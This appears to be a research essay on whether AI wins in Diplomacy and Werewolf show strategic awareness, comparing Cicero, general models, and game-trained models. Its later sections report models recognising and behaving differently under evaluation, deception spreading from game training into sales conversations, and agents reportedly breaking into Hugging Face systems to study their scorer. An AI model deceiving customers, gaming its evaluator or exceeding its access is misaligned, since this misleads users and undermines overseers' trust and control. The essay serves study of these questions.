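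This design makes Cicero's broken promises easier to explain than a general model's. Cicero generates its messages from the orders it plans to issue, so it seldom deliberately lies about its current moves. But it can withhold its plans, and it can change them after a later message without telling the player it made the promise to. A changed plan is therefore the most likely reason for a broken promise, and a log of Cicero's intents would show when the plan changed.

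Bakhtin and colleagues also show how Cicero responds to the same situation when only its opponent's message changes. Cicero, playing France, has asked England to call off their fight. When England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw, and pulls back too. When England answers with hostility, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacks Edinburgh. When England agrees but also demands that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet and leaves the armies where they are. This is direct evidence that Cicero uses messages to predict its opponents. Duffy and colleagues' stories about Kimi-K2 don't provide this kind of evidence.

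### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The percentages are shares of a score, not win rates. Games stopped at the end of 1908. If nobody had reached 18 centres by then, each player's share was proportional to the square of their number of centres, as Brown and colleagues explain. If a game ended with the centres split 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the squares would add up to 200, so the leader would score 64/200, or 32%, and the player in second place 49/200, or 24.5%. A player who always finished second with a share like that would nearly match Cicero's average.

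The opponents' 12.4% average follows from Cicero's 25.8%, because the seven shares in a game add up to 100% and the other six must average (100 − 25.8)/6. The more natural baseline is the 14.3% that seven equal players would average, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if single-game scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4 points, and Cicero was 11.5 points above the baseline.

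The format probably suited Cicero. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 per turn in a game that ran to the end. People have to read and type that many messages while studying the board. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be harder for an agent like Cicero.

The players also didn't know that one of them was an AI. Meta withheld this because, in earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The result therefore shows how well Cicero plays among people who think it is a person.

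### How much the messages contributed

An agent may do well in a negotiation game for reasons other than negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether negotiation helped Cicero by running 180 games, each between seven copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent Cicero's normal messages in 60 games, only messages about specific game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the other 60.

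They then estimated how many supply centres each power and each kind of message was worth. Playing France rather than Russia, the median power, was worth 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best language condition, restricted to game actions, was worth 0.2 centres more than random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). The estimated effect of playing France was 14 times that of the best language condition. This is also a reason for caution about the general-model benchmark, where the tested model always plays France.

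Cicero's planner evidently benefits little from language when it plays against itself. But copies of one agent can predict each other fairly well from the board, so messages add less than they would between people. The interval also allows a benefit as large as 0.9 centres, and the average player has fewer than five. Wongkamjan and colleagues propose a better test, in which Cicero plays people and sends only messages about moves.

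### Twenty wins from 99 seats

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, which the researchers say strongly suggests that its strategy is superhuman.

However, Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good, copies of Cicero would have won about 24 × 99/168, or 14 games. The chance of 20 or more wins would then be about 1%, so Cicero was very probably better than these opponents. But the evidence for this is that Cicero won about six more games than its share of the seats predicts, which is much less dramatic than winning 20 out of 24.

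| Player | Seats | Wins | Wins per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 99 | 20 | 20% |
| Humans | 69 | 4 | 6% |
| All players | 168 | 24 | 14% |

The table assumes that people won the other four games. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't define a win, but it probably means finishing with the most centres, because the games typically ended after 14 movement turns, at the end of 1907, which is early for anyone to own 18. If a win did require 18 centres, the other four games may have had no winner, and the number of wins expected from the seats would be slightly lower.

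Final centre counts are better evidence, because they allow a comparison between Cicero and people playing the same power. Cicero averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was 0.2 centres for Italy but 6.9 for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0. People also played France, the strongest power, in 14 of the 24 games, which makes Cicero's record a little more impressive.

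On the other hand, each person faced several copies of the same agent at once and may have had trouble finding allies. In a survey after the games, 52% of responses disagreed with the statement "I was able to make plans with the AIs", while 31% disagreed with the same statement about other players. In Meta's league Cicero was the only AI at the table, so its result there is better evidence of how it plays among people.

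### Persuasion and broken commitments

For the same 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often a message changed what its recipient did. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in the plan it had recorded before the talks.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
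|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded human recipients about twice as often as Cicero did, but the two did almost equally well when the recipient was Cicero. One explanation is that people are better than Cicero at persuading other people. Another is that people discount what a bot tells them, however well it argues, and these players knew there were bots in the game.

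The human players treated Cicero differently from other people. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller relative difference but still a large one.

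It is less certain how well people could tell who was a bot. Their guesses reached an average F-score of 0.81 by the end of a game. An F-score combines the share of bots that a player found with the share of accusations that were right. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who accused everybody would have scored about 0.8. To find out whether Cicero's arguments or its reputation held it back, researchers could hide which players are bots and have a person write some of Cicero's messages.

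Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but only about half of the detector's 39 flags in the accuracy check were correct (a precision of 0.51). The detector wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that broke no commitment. This false alarm rate of about 0.4% is more than half of Cicero's measured rate of broken commitments towards people, 0.76%.

If false alarms and missed cases were equally common for all senders, the true rates would be about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to each other. Correcting for errors would then widen the gap from a factor of two to a factor of three. But the errors came partly from trouble with complicated English. If people write more complicated messages than Cicero does, more of their messages would be falsely flagged, and the gap would be smaller.

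These rates can't be compared with the much higher 35 to 51% that Duffy and colleagues report for general models. Duffy and colleagues divide by the number of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by the number of messages, most of which contain no promise.

### Two very different tests

The tests of Cicero and of general models differ in nearly every other respect too.

| | Cicero in Meta's league | General models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark |
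|---|---|---|
| Where planning happens | A search program with a learned value function | In the language model, with help from the harness |
| Training for Diplomacy | 125,261 human games, then self-play | None intended, though training text may cover the game |
| Opponents | 82 people | Six copies of Devstral-Small |
| Negotiation | Five minutes per turn | Three rounds of messages per turn |
| End of game | 1908 | 1925 |
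| Score | Share based on squared centres | Years survived plus centres, with a bonus for winning |
| Human baseline | Yes | No |

Cicero's 25.8% and o3's 41.2 points are therefore on unrelated scales. We also can't rank the two systems by how each did against its own opponents, because beating Devstral-Small and beating league players differ greatly in difficulty.

When interpreting a game, it matters most where the planning happens. The researchers could replace Cicero's messages with random ones and still have a strong player, because its planner doesn't depend on the messages it writes. A general model uses the same network to read the board, judge promises, choose orders and write to its neighbours, so if it plays well, we can't identify which part did the planning.

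### Winning without strategic awareness

Of the five claims that people make about a model that wins, the first three are true of Cicero. It plays competently, it plans, and it predicts its opponents from what they say and do. The fourth claim, that the model understands power outside the game, is not true of Cicero. Its planner works with a map, the units on it and the probabilities of different orders. The dialogue model was trained on internet text and may well contain facts about coups and elections, but the planner doesn't use them. The planner couldn't represent Carlsmith's test question about what would follow if the system gained more computing power.

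Cicero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that winning at Diplomacy shows strategic awareness. It is a strong one because Cicero won by negotiating with people in a game that seems to require an understanding of power.

Cicero's messages would also mislead a reader about how far ahead it planned. In a test game against one of its developers, Cicero played Austria, and Italy asked about its long-term plans. Cicero recommended the Lepanto, a two-year opening against Turkey, and called it really strong. If o3 had sent this message, it would look like evidence of long-range planning. But Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions. Any orders for future turns in its intents came from a model that imitates people. Cicero's advice was what a good player might say at that point, but its planner had not worked out a two-year campaign.

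Observers drew strong conclusions from Cicero's play. Wongkamjan and colleagues quote *The Washington Post*, which called the model "adept at negotiation and trickery". The claim of trickery is hard to reconcile with Cicero's design, which bases messages on the moves it plans to make, and with its low rate of broken commitments.

Cicero provides only limited evidence about general models, which have no search program and must find good moves in some other way. It shows that a system can win without strategic awareness, but not how often a winning general model would lack it. A general model might use what it knows about real alliances to judge a promise in the game, which Cicero's planner cannot do. A win alone would not show this, because a system like Cicero could also win.

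### Richelieu, a general model with a large harness

Two later agents fall between Cicero and an ordinary general model. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a negotiating agent that runs on general models such as GPT-4 without changing their weights. Its harness has the model identify its friends and enemies, set a goal for the next few turns, check that goal against similar past situations, negotiate, and write its orders, in that fixed order. During negotiation, the model must also assess whether the other player is lying and whether to deceive that player.

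The past situations come from games that Richelieu played against itself, so it needs no records of human games. But its prompt does contain human advice, including a recommendation to ally with distant countries against neighbours and a statement that it can actively deceive others.

Guan and colleagues had Richelieu and Cicero play in the same games. With four Richelieus and three Ciceros, each Richelieu won 6.83% of games and each Cicero 6.03%. With three Richelieus and four Ciceros, the rates were 6.70% and 6.10%. They give no error bars but say that a result is typically based on 1,000 games. If each arrangement had that many, Richelieu won 474 of the 899 games that had an outright winner, compared with about 450 expected from its share of the seats. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Richelieu's lead is clearer when games in which nobody reached 18 centres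 are included, because it then finished first about 1,070 times, compared with about 990 expected. Richelieu was probably slightly better than Cicero under these conditions.

Guan and colleagues also added the parts of the harness one at a time, with three copies of the agent playing four Ciceros.

| Harness | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the framework | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adds a view of the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
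| Adds goals for the next few turns | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adds the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adds memory and reflection | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adds experience from self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

A defeat means the player lost all its centres or someone else won outright. Asking the model to set a goal increased wins the most. The negotiation steps added only half a percentage point, which fits the finding that Cicero gained little from talking. However, each part's contribution may depend on the order in which the researchers added them.

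The paper also includes a rare test of opponent modelling. In games where Richelieu played all seven powers, GPT-4 identified the other players' relationships correctly 86% of the time and their current goals 75% of the time. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. All the players followed the same series of steps, which should make their goals easier to identify.

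### DipLLM, a language model trained for the board

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 specifically to play no-press Diplomacy, which has no negotiation. The training examples came from an older agent that imitates human play, and the researchers used a form of piKL to work out how good different orders were. The language model thus learned to reproduce the results of a search much like Cicero's.

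In a mixed group of agents, DipLLM averaged a score of 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. With standard errors of at most 0.3 points, the lead is unlikely to be chance. But both agents played without searching during the game, so Cicero lacked part of what made it strong. Xu and colleagues also tested DipLLM against six copies of Cicero that did search. They say DipLLM won more than one game in seven, but a table in their appendix gives its win rate against Cicero as 13.1%, which is less than one in seven.

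The paper's best-known claim is that DipLLM surpassed Cicero with only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. Xu and colleagues estimated this figure from the computing hardware used, because Cicero's developers had not published the amount of data. The claim also covers only the moves, since DipLLM has no counterpart to Cicero's system for talking to people.

Xu and colleagues' experiment on how to ask for orders is more useful for judging general models. It compared asking a model for all its orders at once with asking for one unit's order at a time, both before and after training. The model played against six copies of the older imitation agent.

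| Version of Llama 3 | Average score |
|---|---|
| All orders at once, untrained | 0.2% |
| All orders at once, trained | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time, untrained | 9.9% |
| One unit at a time, trained | 29.4% |

The same model went from 0.2% to 9.9% without any training because the researchers changed the prompt. Some of this gain may come from a shortlist of orders in the prompt. In the sample that Xu and colleagues print, the shortlist gives a fleet six candidate orders but omits holding, which is always legal. This rules out the passive play that held back many models in Duffy and colleagues' tests.

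### What weak play leaves open

The low scores of GPT-4 and Llama 3 came largely from trouble organising a decision that involves many units and a long prompt, so GPT-4's 0.4% against Cicero does not show that it had no grasp of power. GPT-4 won 6.7% of its games with the full Richelieu harness, and Llama 3 improved about fiftyfold when it had to consider only one unit at a time, even though neither change taught the model what power over people leads to in the real world.

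A general model's weak play in Diplomacy is evidence against its competence at the game and, to a lesser degree, against its planning within the game. A retired ambassador who had never seen a Diplomacy board would also lose to Cicero, and would probably write some illegal orders, but nobody would conclude from this that the ambassador didn't understand power. Weak play would count against strategic awareness only if models with that awareness played noticeably better than models without it. There is little reason to assume they do, because Cicero got its skill from search and a value function.

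### The missing match

The closest match to a direct comparison in these studies is GPT-4 without the framework against Cicero, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Xu and colleagues tested newer models, but against DipLLM and without messages. DipLLM averaged 60.7%, while OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 16.3%, DeepSeek's R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. Since DipLLM was only slightly ahead of Cicero, these models would probably have lost to Cicero too. This inference is indirect, because an agent can do well against one opponent and badly against another, and it doesn't cover negotiation or models released since. None of these studies tests a current general model against Cicero or skilled human players.

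Meta has published Cicero's code, so researchers could run a match between Cicero and a general model. They should give the general model one seat, rotate it through all seven powers, and play both with and without messages.

Researchers could also swap parts of the two systems. In one version, Cicero's planner would choose the moves and the general model would negotiate. In the other, the general model would choose the moves and Cicero's dialogue model would write messages based on them. If the general model improved greatly with Cicero's planner, its main weakness would be choosing moves. If Cicero's planner did better in games with people when the general model wrote its messages, the general model would add something to negotiation that Cicero lacked.

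## Whether skill inside a game shows awareness outside it

Beating Cicero would show that a general-purpose model is very good at Diplomacy, but the model might still lack strategic awareness, since Cicero wins without it. Even excellent play would not establish stronger claims about awareness outside the game, because Diplomacy's rules give players their options and goal, define what counts as power, and allow everyone to lie.

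### Ready-made options and goals

The prompt in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark gives the model a list of legal orders and the goal of controlling 18 supply centres. Much of planning at work is noticing that an option exists. Someone whose project is stuck might ask for more money, borrow a colleague or go over the boss's head, but they have to think of these options without a list.

An even more important difference is that the game supplies the goal. Carlsmith worries about a system that has some other objective and seeks power because power would help achieve it. In Diplomacy, gaining territory is the objective, so a model that pursues it is following instructions. The same model might never recognize that power would be useful in a task that doesn't mention power.

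A test that closes this gap would give the model an ordinary goal and no list of moves. For example, a model could run a simulated company's deliveries for a year and be free to write to anyone in the company. In one version, slow purchasing causes most delays, and control of the purchasing budget would prevent them. In the other, the weather causes most delays. A strategically aware model should see that controlling the budget would help only in the first version. If it asks for the budget equally often in both, it probably just has a habit of asking for things. If it never asks, it may have thought the request improper, so researchers should also ask it what would reduce the delays.

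### Power by rule

In Diplomacy, each supply centre supports one unit, no matter how a player gained it. Inhabitants never rebel and armies never refuse orders, so a player can measure a rival's power by counting supply centres. Outside the game, power depends on whether people cooperate. For example, a deputy may control the staff and payroll even though the department head has the title.

Asking a model about such cases tests what it knows, but strategic awareness also requires using that knowledge to plan. Researchers could put the model in an invented organisation, ask it to get a proposal approved, and then change who controls the staff without changing anyone's title. A model that plans with an understanding of power should approach a different person after the change. The test would need several kinds of organisation and a comparison group of people doing the same task.

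### Permission to lie

Diplomacy and Werewolf both allow lying, so a false message in either game may be role-play, like a bluff in poker. A player who bluffs well in a game may still be honest with customers.

To find out whether skill inside a game shows awareness outside it, researchers would have to keep the incentive to deceive but remove the permission that the game gives. For example, they could have a model sell a product with a known fault, when admitting the fault might lose the sale. They would also need a version in which the model has nothing to lose by being honest, because a model that gets the facts wrong there is making mistakes rather than lying.

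### The argument from components

Duffy and colleagues, who built a Diplomacy test for language models, think that well-timed betrayals and long-term plans go beyond pattern matching. Because even small models can complete a game, they suggest that strategic reasoning emerges naturally from large-scale language modelling. They also note that models differ less in Diplomacy than on ordinary language benchmarks, and suggest that strategic reasoning may be a fundamental ability that small models already have. A simpler explanation for the small differences is that every model whose France survives to 1925 gets the same 25 points.

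Kelly, writing for Game Arena, says that Werewolf tests communication, negotiation and the handling of ambiguity, which AI agents will need when they work with people. Kelly also values the game as a way to study deception "without the stakes of real-world deployment". The lack of stakes makes the research safer, but it is also a reason to doubt that the results carry over outside the game, because stakes strongly influence whether people lie.

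The strongest argument that skill inside a game shows awareness outside it starts from the abilities that strategic awareness requires. Anyone who plans with an understanding of power has to predict how other people will respond and accept a loss now for a gain later. Some games test both abilities. Cicero has both, but its developers built and trained them for Diplomacy, so it can't use them anywhere else. A general-purpose model learned whatever abilities it has from broad text, and the same network that predicts Germany's next move in Diplomacy also holds a great deal of information about elections and coups. On this view, it would be surprising if the model could use its social skills only in the game.

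I find this persuasive up to a point. Evidence for a necessary component should raise our confidence in the whole, but only so far. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has both components, and a 30% chance that a model with both would also apply them to real power. The observer should then put strategic awareness at 15%. A game that proved beyond doubt that the model had both components would raise this to 30%. More games of the same kind could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt concerns something that isn't in them. (The numbers are invented.)

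The argument also works only if abilities learned from broad text are themselves broad, and they need not be. For example, a model can learn from text about Diplomacy how players treat Austria, and that knowledge may not be useful elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out whether game skills carry over to other tasks.

### From games to mathematics

Researchers usually train a model on games and then test it on something else. In the best-known example, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), they trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself, and training made it more likely to repeat what the winning side had done. The researchers then gave each model eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

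| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gain of 10.5 points in the first row is large, given that this training included no mathematics. But the first three models are base models, which have learned to continue text with little or no training in following instructions. The last two had already been trained to follow instructions, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

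Much of what Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the game training was probably how to work through a problem and give a usable answer, which most models in Diplomacy exhibitions can already do. Before the training, it won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player moving at random won 24.5%. It also won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which wasn't among the training games. Every game-trained version won at least 97% of its Pig Dice games, but so did the standard instruction-trained version, which had no game training.

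Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it gained less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did. It had apparently learned to exploit one opponent, so its rising win rate was a poor guide to its ability elsewhere.

A later study, *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on the size of the effect. The researchers reran SPIRAL with its official code and tested the resulting model on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems. It scored 45%, compared with 50% for the untrained model, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The gap between the rerun and the untrained model is only two problems, but on a larger set of 500 problems the rerun scored about 71%, compared with 78.2% in the original study.

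Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins alone can teach a model rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the game. So they had GPT-4 rate how abstract the model's reasoning was, and gave more weight to games with higher ratings. Their model reached 60% on AMC-23, a mathematics test. But GPT-4's ratings favored listing cases and computing expected values, which is also how people write solutions to mathematics problems, so the improvement can't be credited to the games alone.

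Skills can also carry over from games that have no opponent. According to *GlyphBench* (2026), lmgame-Bench found that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved models' results in other games, planning problems and a simulated shopping task. This doesn't show that the models learned anything about power. These studies suggest that games can teach models to work through cases, which helps with planning, but they don't test whether a model understands what other people want.

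### From Diplomacy to customer support

Duffy (2026) makes the boldest claim about Diplomacy itself in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*. His company, Good Start Labs, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. He reports that the model improved by over 10% on other games, such as the card game Hanabi, and did better on benchmarks of customer support and industrial maintenance. He suggests that Diplomacy trains a model to keep track of context and cope with shifting priorities.

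That may be right, but testing it requires a control. Both Diplomacy and customer-support tests require a model to use software tools in the right format over many turns, and practice at almost any long task might help with that. Comparing the Diplomacy-trained model with a second copy trained for just as long on another task, such as booking hotel rooms, would show how much Diplomacy adds. Duffy also has a commercial interest in the answer.

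Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes a version of the same base model trained to play France, which may be the version in the article. Its average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while its average number of supply centres rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. The reward included a small bonus for each message sent during movement phases, and the number of turns per episode nearly doubled, so part of the rise in reward may have come from sending more messages. The run stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates and had no separate test.

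### From Werewolf to other games of deception

The most informative study of social skills is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, and held back three others for testing. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won and then practised against Google's Gemma-3-27B, with wins and losses as the main reward.

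On the three training games, the model's win rate against Gemma rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and 81% after practice. On the other three games, imitation made almost no difference, and practice raised the rate from 40% to 54%.

The gain on new games was not reliable across training runs. He et al. report the main run's score from the point in training where it did best on those games. When they repeated the training, the second run scored 38% at the same point, slightly below the score before training. Ten further runs, which played half as many games per round of training and were all measured at a fixed point, averaged 46%, so a gain of about 6 points is probably a fairer estimate than the main run's. In a tournament of 17 games, the improvement came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, from bargaining games. Performance in bluffing games did not change significantly.

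The model's improvement carried over to a new opponent when it had to find the hidden players, but not when it had to deceive. In the finding role, its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played in training, rose from 41% to 57%. In the deceiving role, its win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen, so it had learned to fool Gemma specifically. Someone who saw only the games against Gemma might have credited the model with a better understanding of other minds.

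*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training especially improved how well models read other players, while gains in influencing those players depended more on rewards for specific behaviour.

Even when models get better at finding liars, they may be using less insight than it appears. In one game of Werewolf, the seer accused Kathleen and Laura of pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Following the seer is a good way for villagers to win, and it doesn't require them to work out what Kathleen was thinking.

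### Lying after the game

He and colleagues also tested whether the training changed how the model treats people outside the game. They used AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. A partial lie here means concealing the truth or being vague about it.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
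|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of practice | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds of practice | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After practice, the model told fewer outright falsehoods, but partial lies replaced them, and the share of truthful answers didn't change significantly. The same shift appeared in the games, where the model told fewer lies that could be disproved from the record and more often accused players it knew to be innocent. He et al. think the preference carried over from one setting to the other.

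This is the best evidence here on whether deceit stays inside a game, and it suggests that deceit can spread beyond it, but there are other explanations. After practice, the model took no action on about 4% of its turns, and a judge could mistake silence for concealment. The study also included no comparison with a model that practised a purely cooperative game, so the shift could be a side effect of this kind of training in general. The result also concerns training, and the models in Every's exhibition did not learn from their games, so their betrayals can't have changed how they treat anyone afterwards.

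### Whether a model recognises a test

None of this bears on situational awareness, which researchers test for directly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early test, the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, as covering several aspects of self-knowledge, including whether a model can recognise an evaluation. It also cites a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify transcripts of safety tests as tests and often state their exact purpose.

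*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six models to distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts in ordinary use. In every model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would correctly identify which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt. But a probe can also pick up differences in style, and a model may represent a difference without acting on it.

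What models write is a poor guide to whether they have recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. It treats this rate as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was working.

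Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its expressed awareness of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In other experiments, the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

### What a player might think the game is for

Neither Duffy and colleagues nor He and colleagues report checking whether their players interpreted the game as a test. A Diplomacy prompt makes clear that the model is playing a game, but the model could still infer different reasons why someone is running it, and each could lead to a different style of play.

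| What the model takes the game for | Likely play | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of strategic skill | Breaks promises when that pays | The model is treacherous |
| A test of honesty | Keeps promises even at a cost | The model is peaceful, or plays badly |
| Entertainment | Dramatic speeches and reversals | The model is a schemer |

Claude's refusal to betray anyone in Every's exhibition fits the second row, but it could have other explanations. If Claude suspected a test of honesty, its refusal would be evidence of situational awareness, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

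Researchers could test how much these beliefs matter by replaying a saved position in which breaking a promise would help the model. Three versions of the prompt would each add one sentence, saying that the results will rank strategic skill, assess honesty or entertain an audience. A fourth would add nothing. If the model breaks its promise in 60% of runs when told the results will rank skill and 20% when told they will assess honesty, its apparent character depends heavily on what it thinks the game is for. This wouldn't show what the model believes when the prompt gives no purpose, but it would be a hint if the model broke its promise about as often in the fourth version as in one of the others.

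A better method would use a visible marker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (optional notes in computer code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The hints show when the model is treating a task as a test, even if it never mentions one. Someone could train a Diplomacy player to have a similar harmless habit, such as signing its messages in a particular way, and see in which games the habit appears. Its appearance would be evidence that the model was treating a game as a test only if the habit were common in ordinary evaluations and rare in ordinary use.

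### Agents at work

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the research organisation METR. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

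The agents' interest in their scorer bears more directly on situational awareness than a game win does, because an agent can hardly set out to study its scorer without representing that it has one. A Diplomacy player, by contrast, can win while attending only to the map and the messages. In addition, no one had listed studying the scorer as an option for the agents.

Studying a scorer still does not prove full situational awareness, which in Berglund and colleagues' sense includes knowing how developers build and test models like oneself. Agents may learn in training to pursue whatever sets their score without much understanding of their position. Studying a scorer also does not show that an agent understands power over people.

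Researchers could look for the same behaviour on a small scale in Diplomacy, because Duffy and colleagues' scoring formula rewards survival while the only goal in the prompt is to reach 18 centres. They could describe the formula in a file that the players are allowed to open but that the prompt doesn't mention. A player that finds the file and then stops taking risks to reach 18 centres would be trying to score well with its evaluator instead of trying to win.
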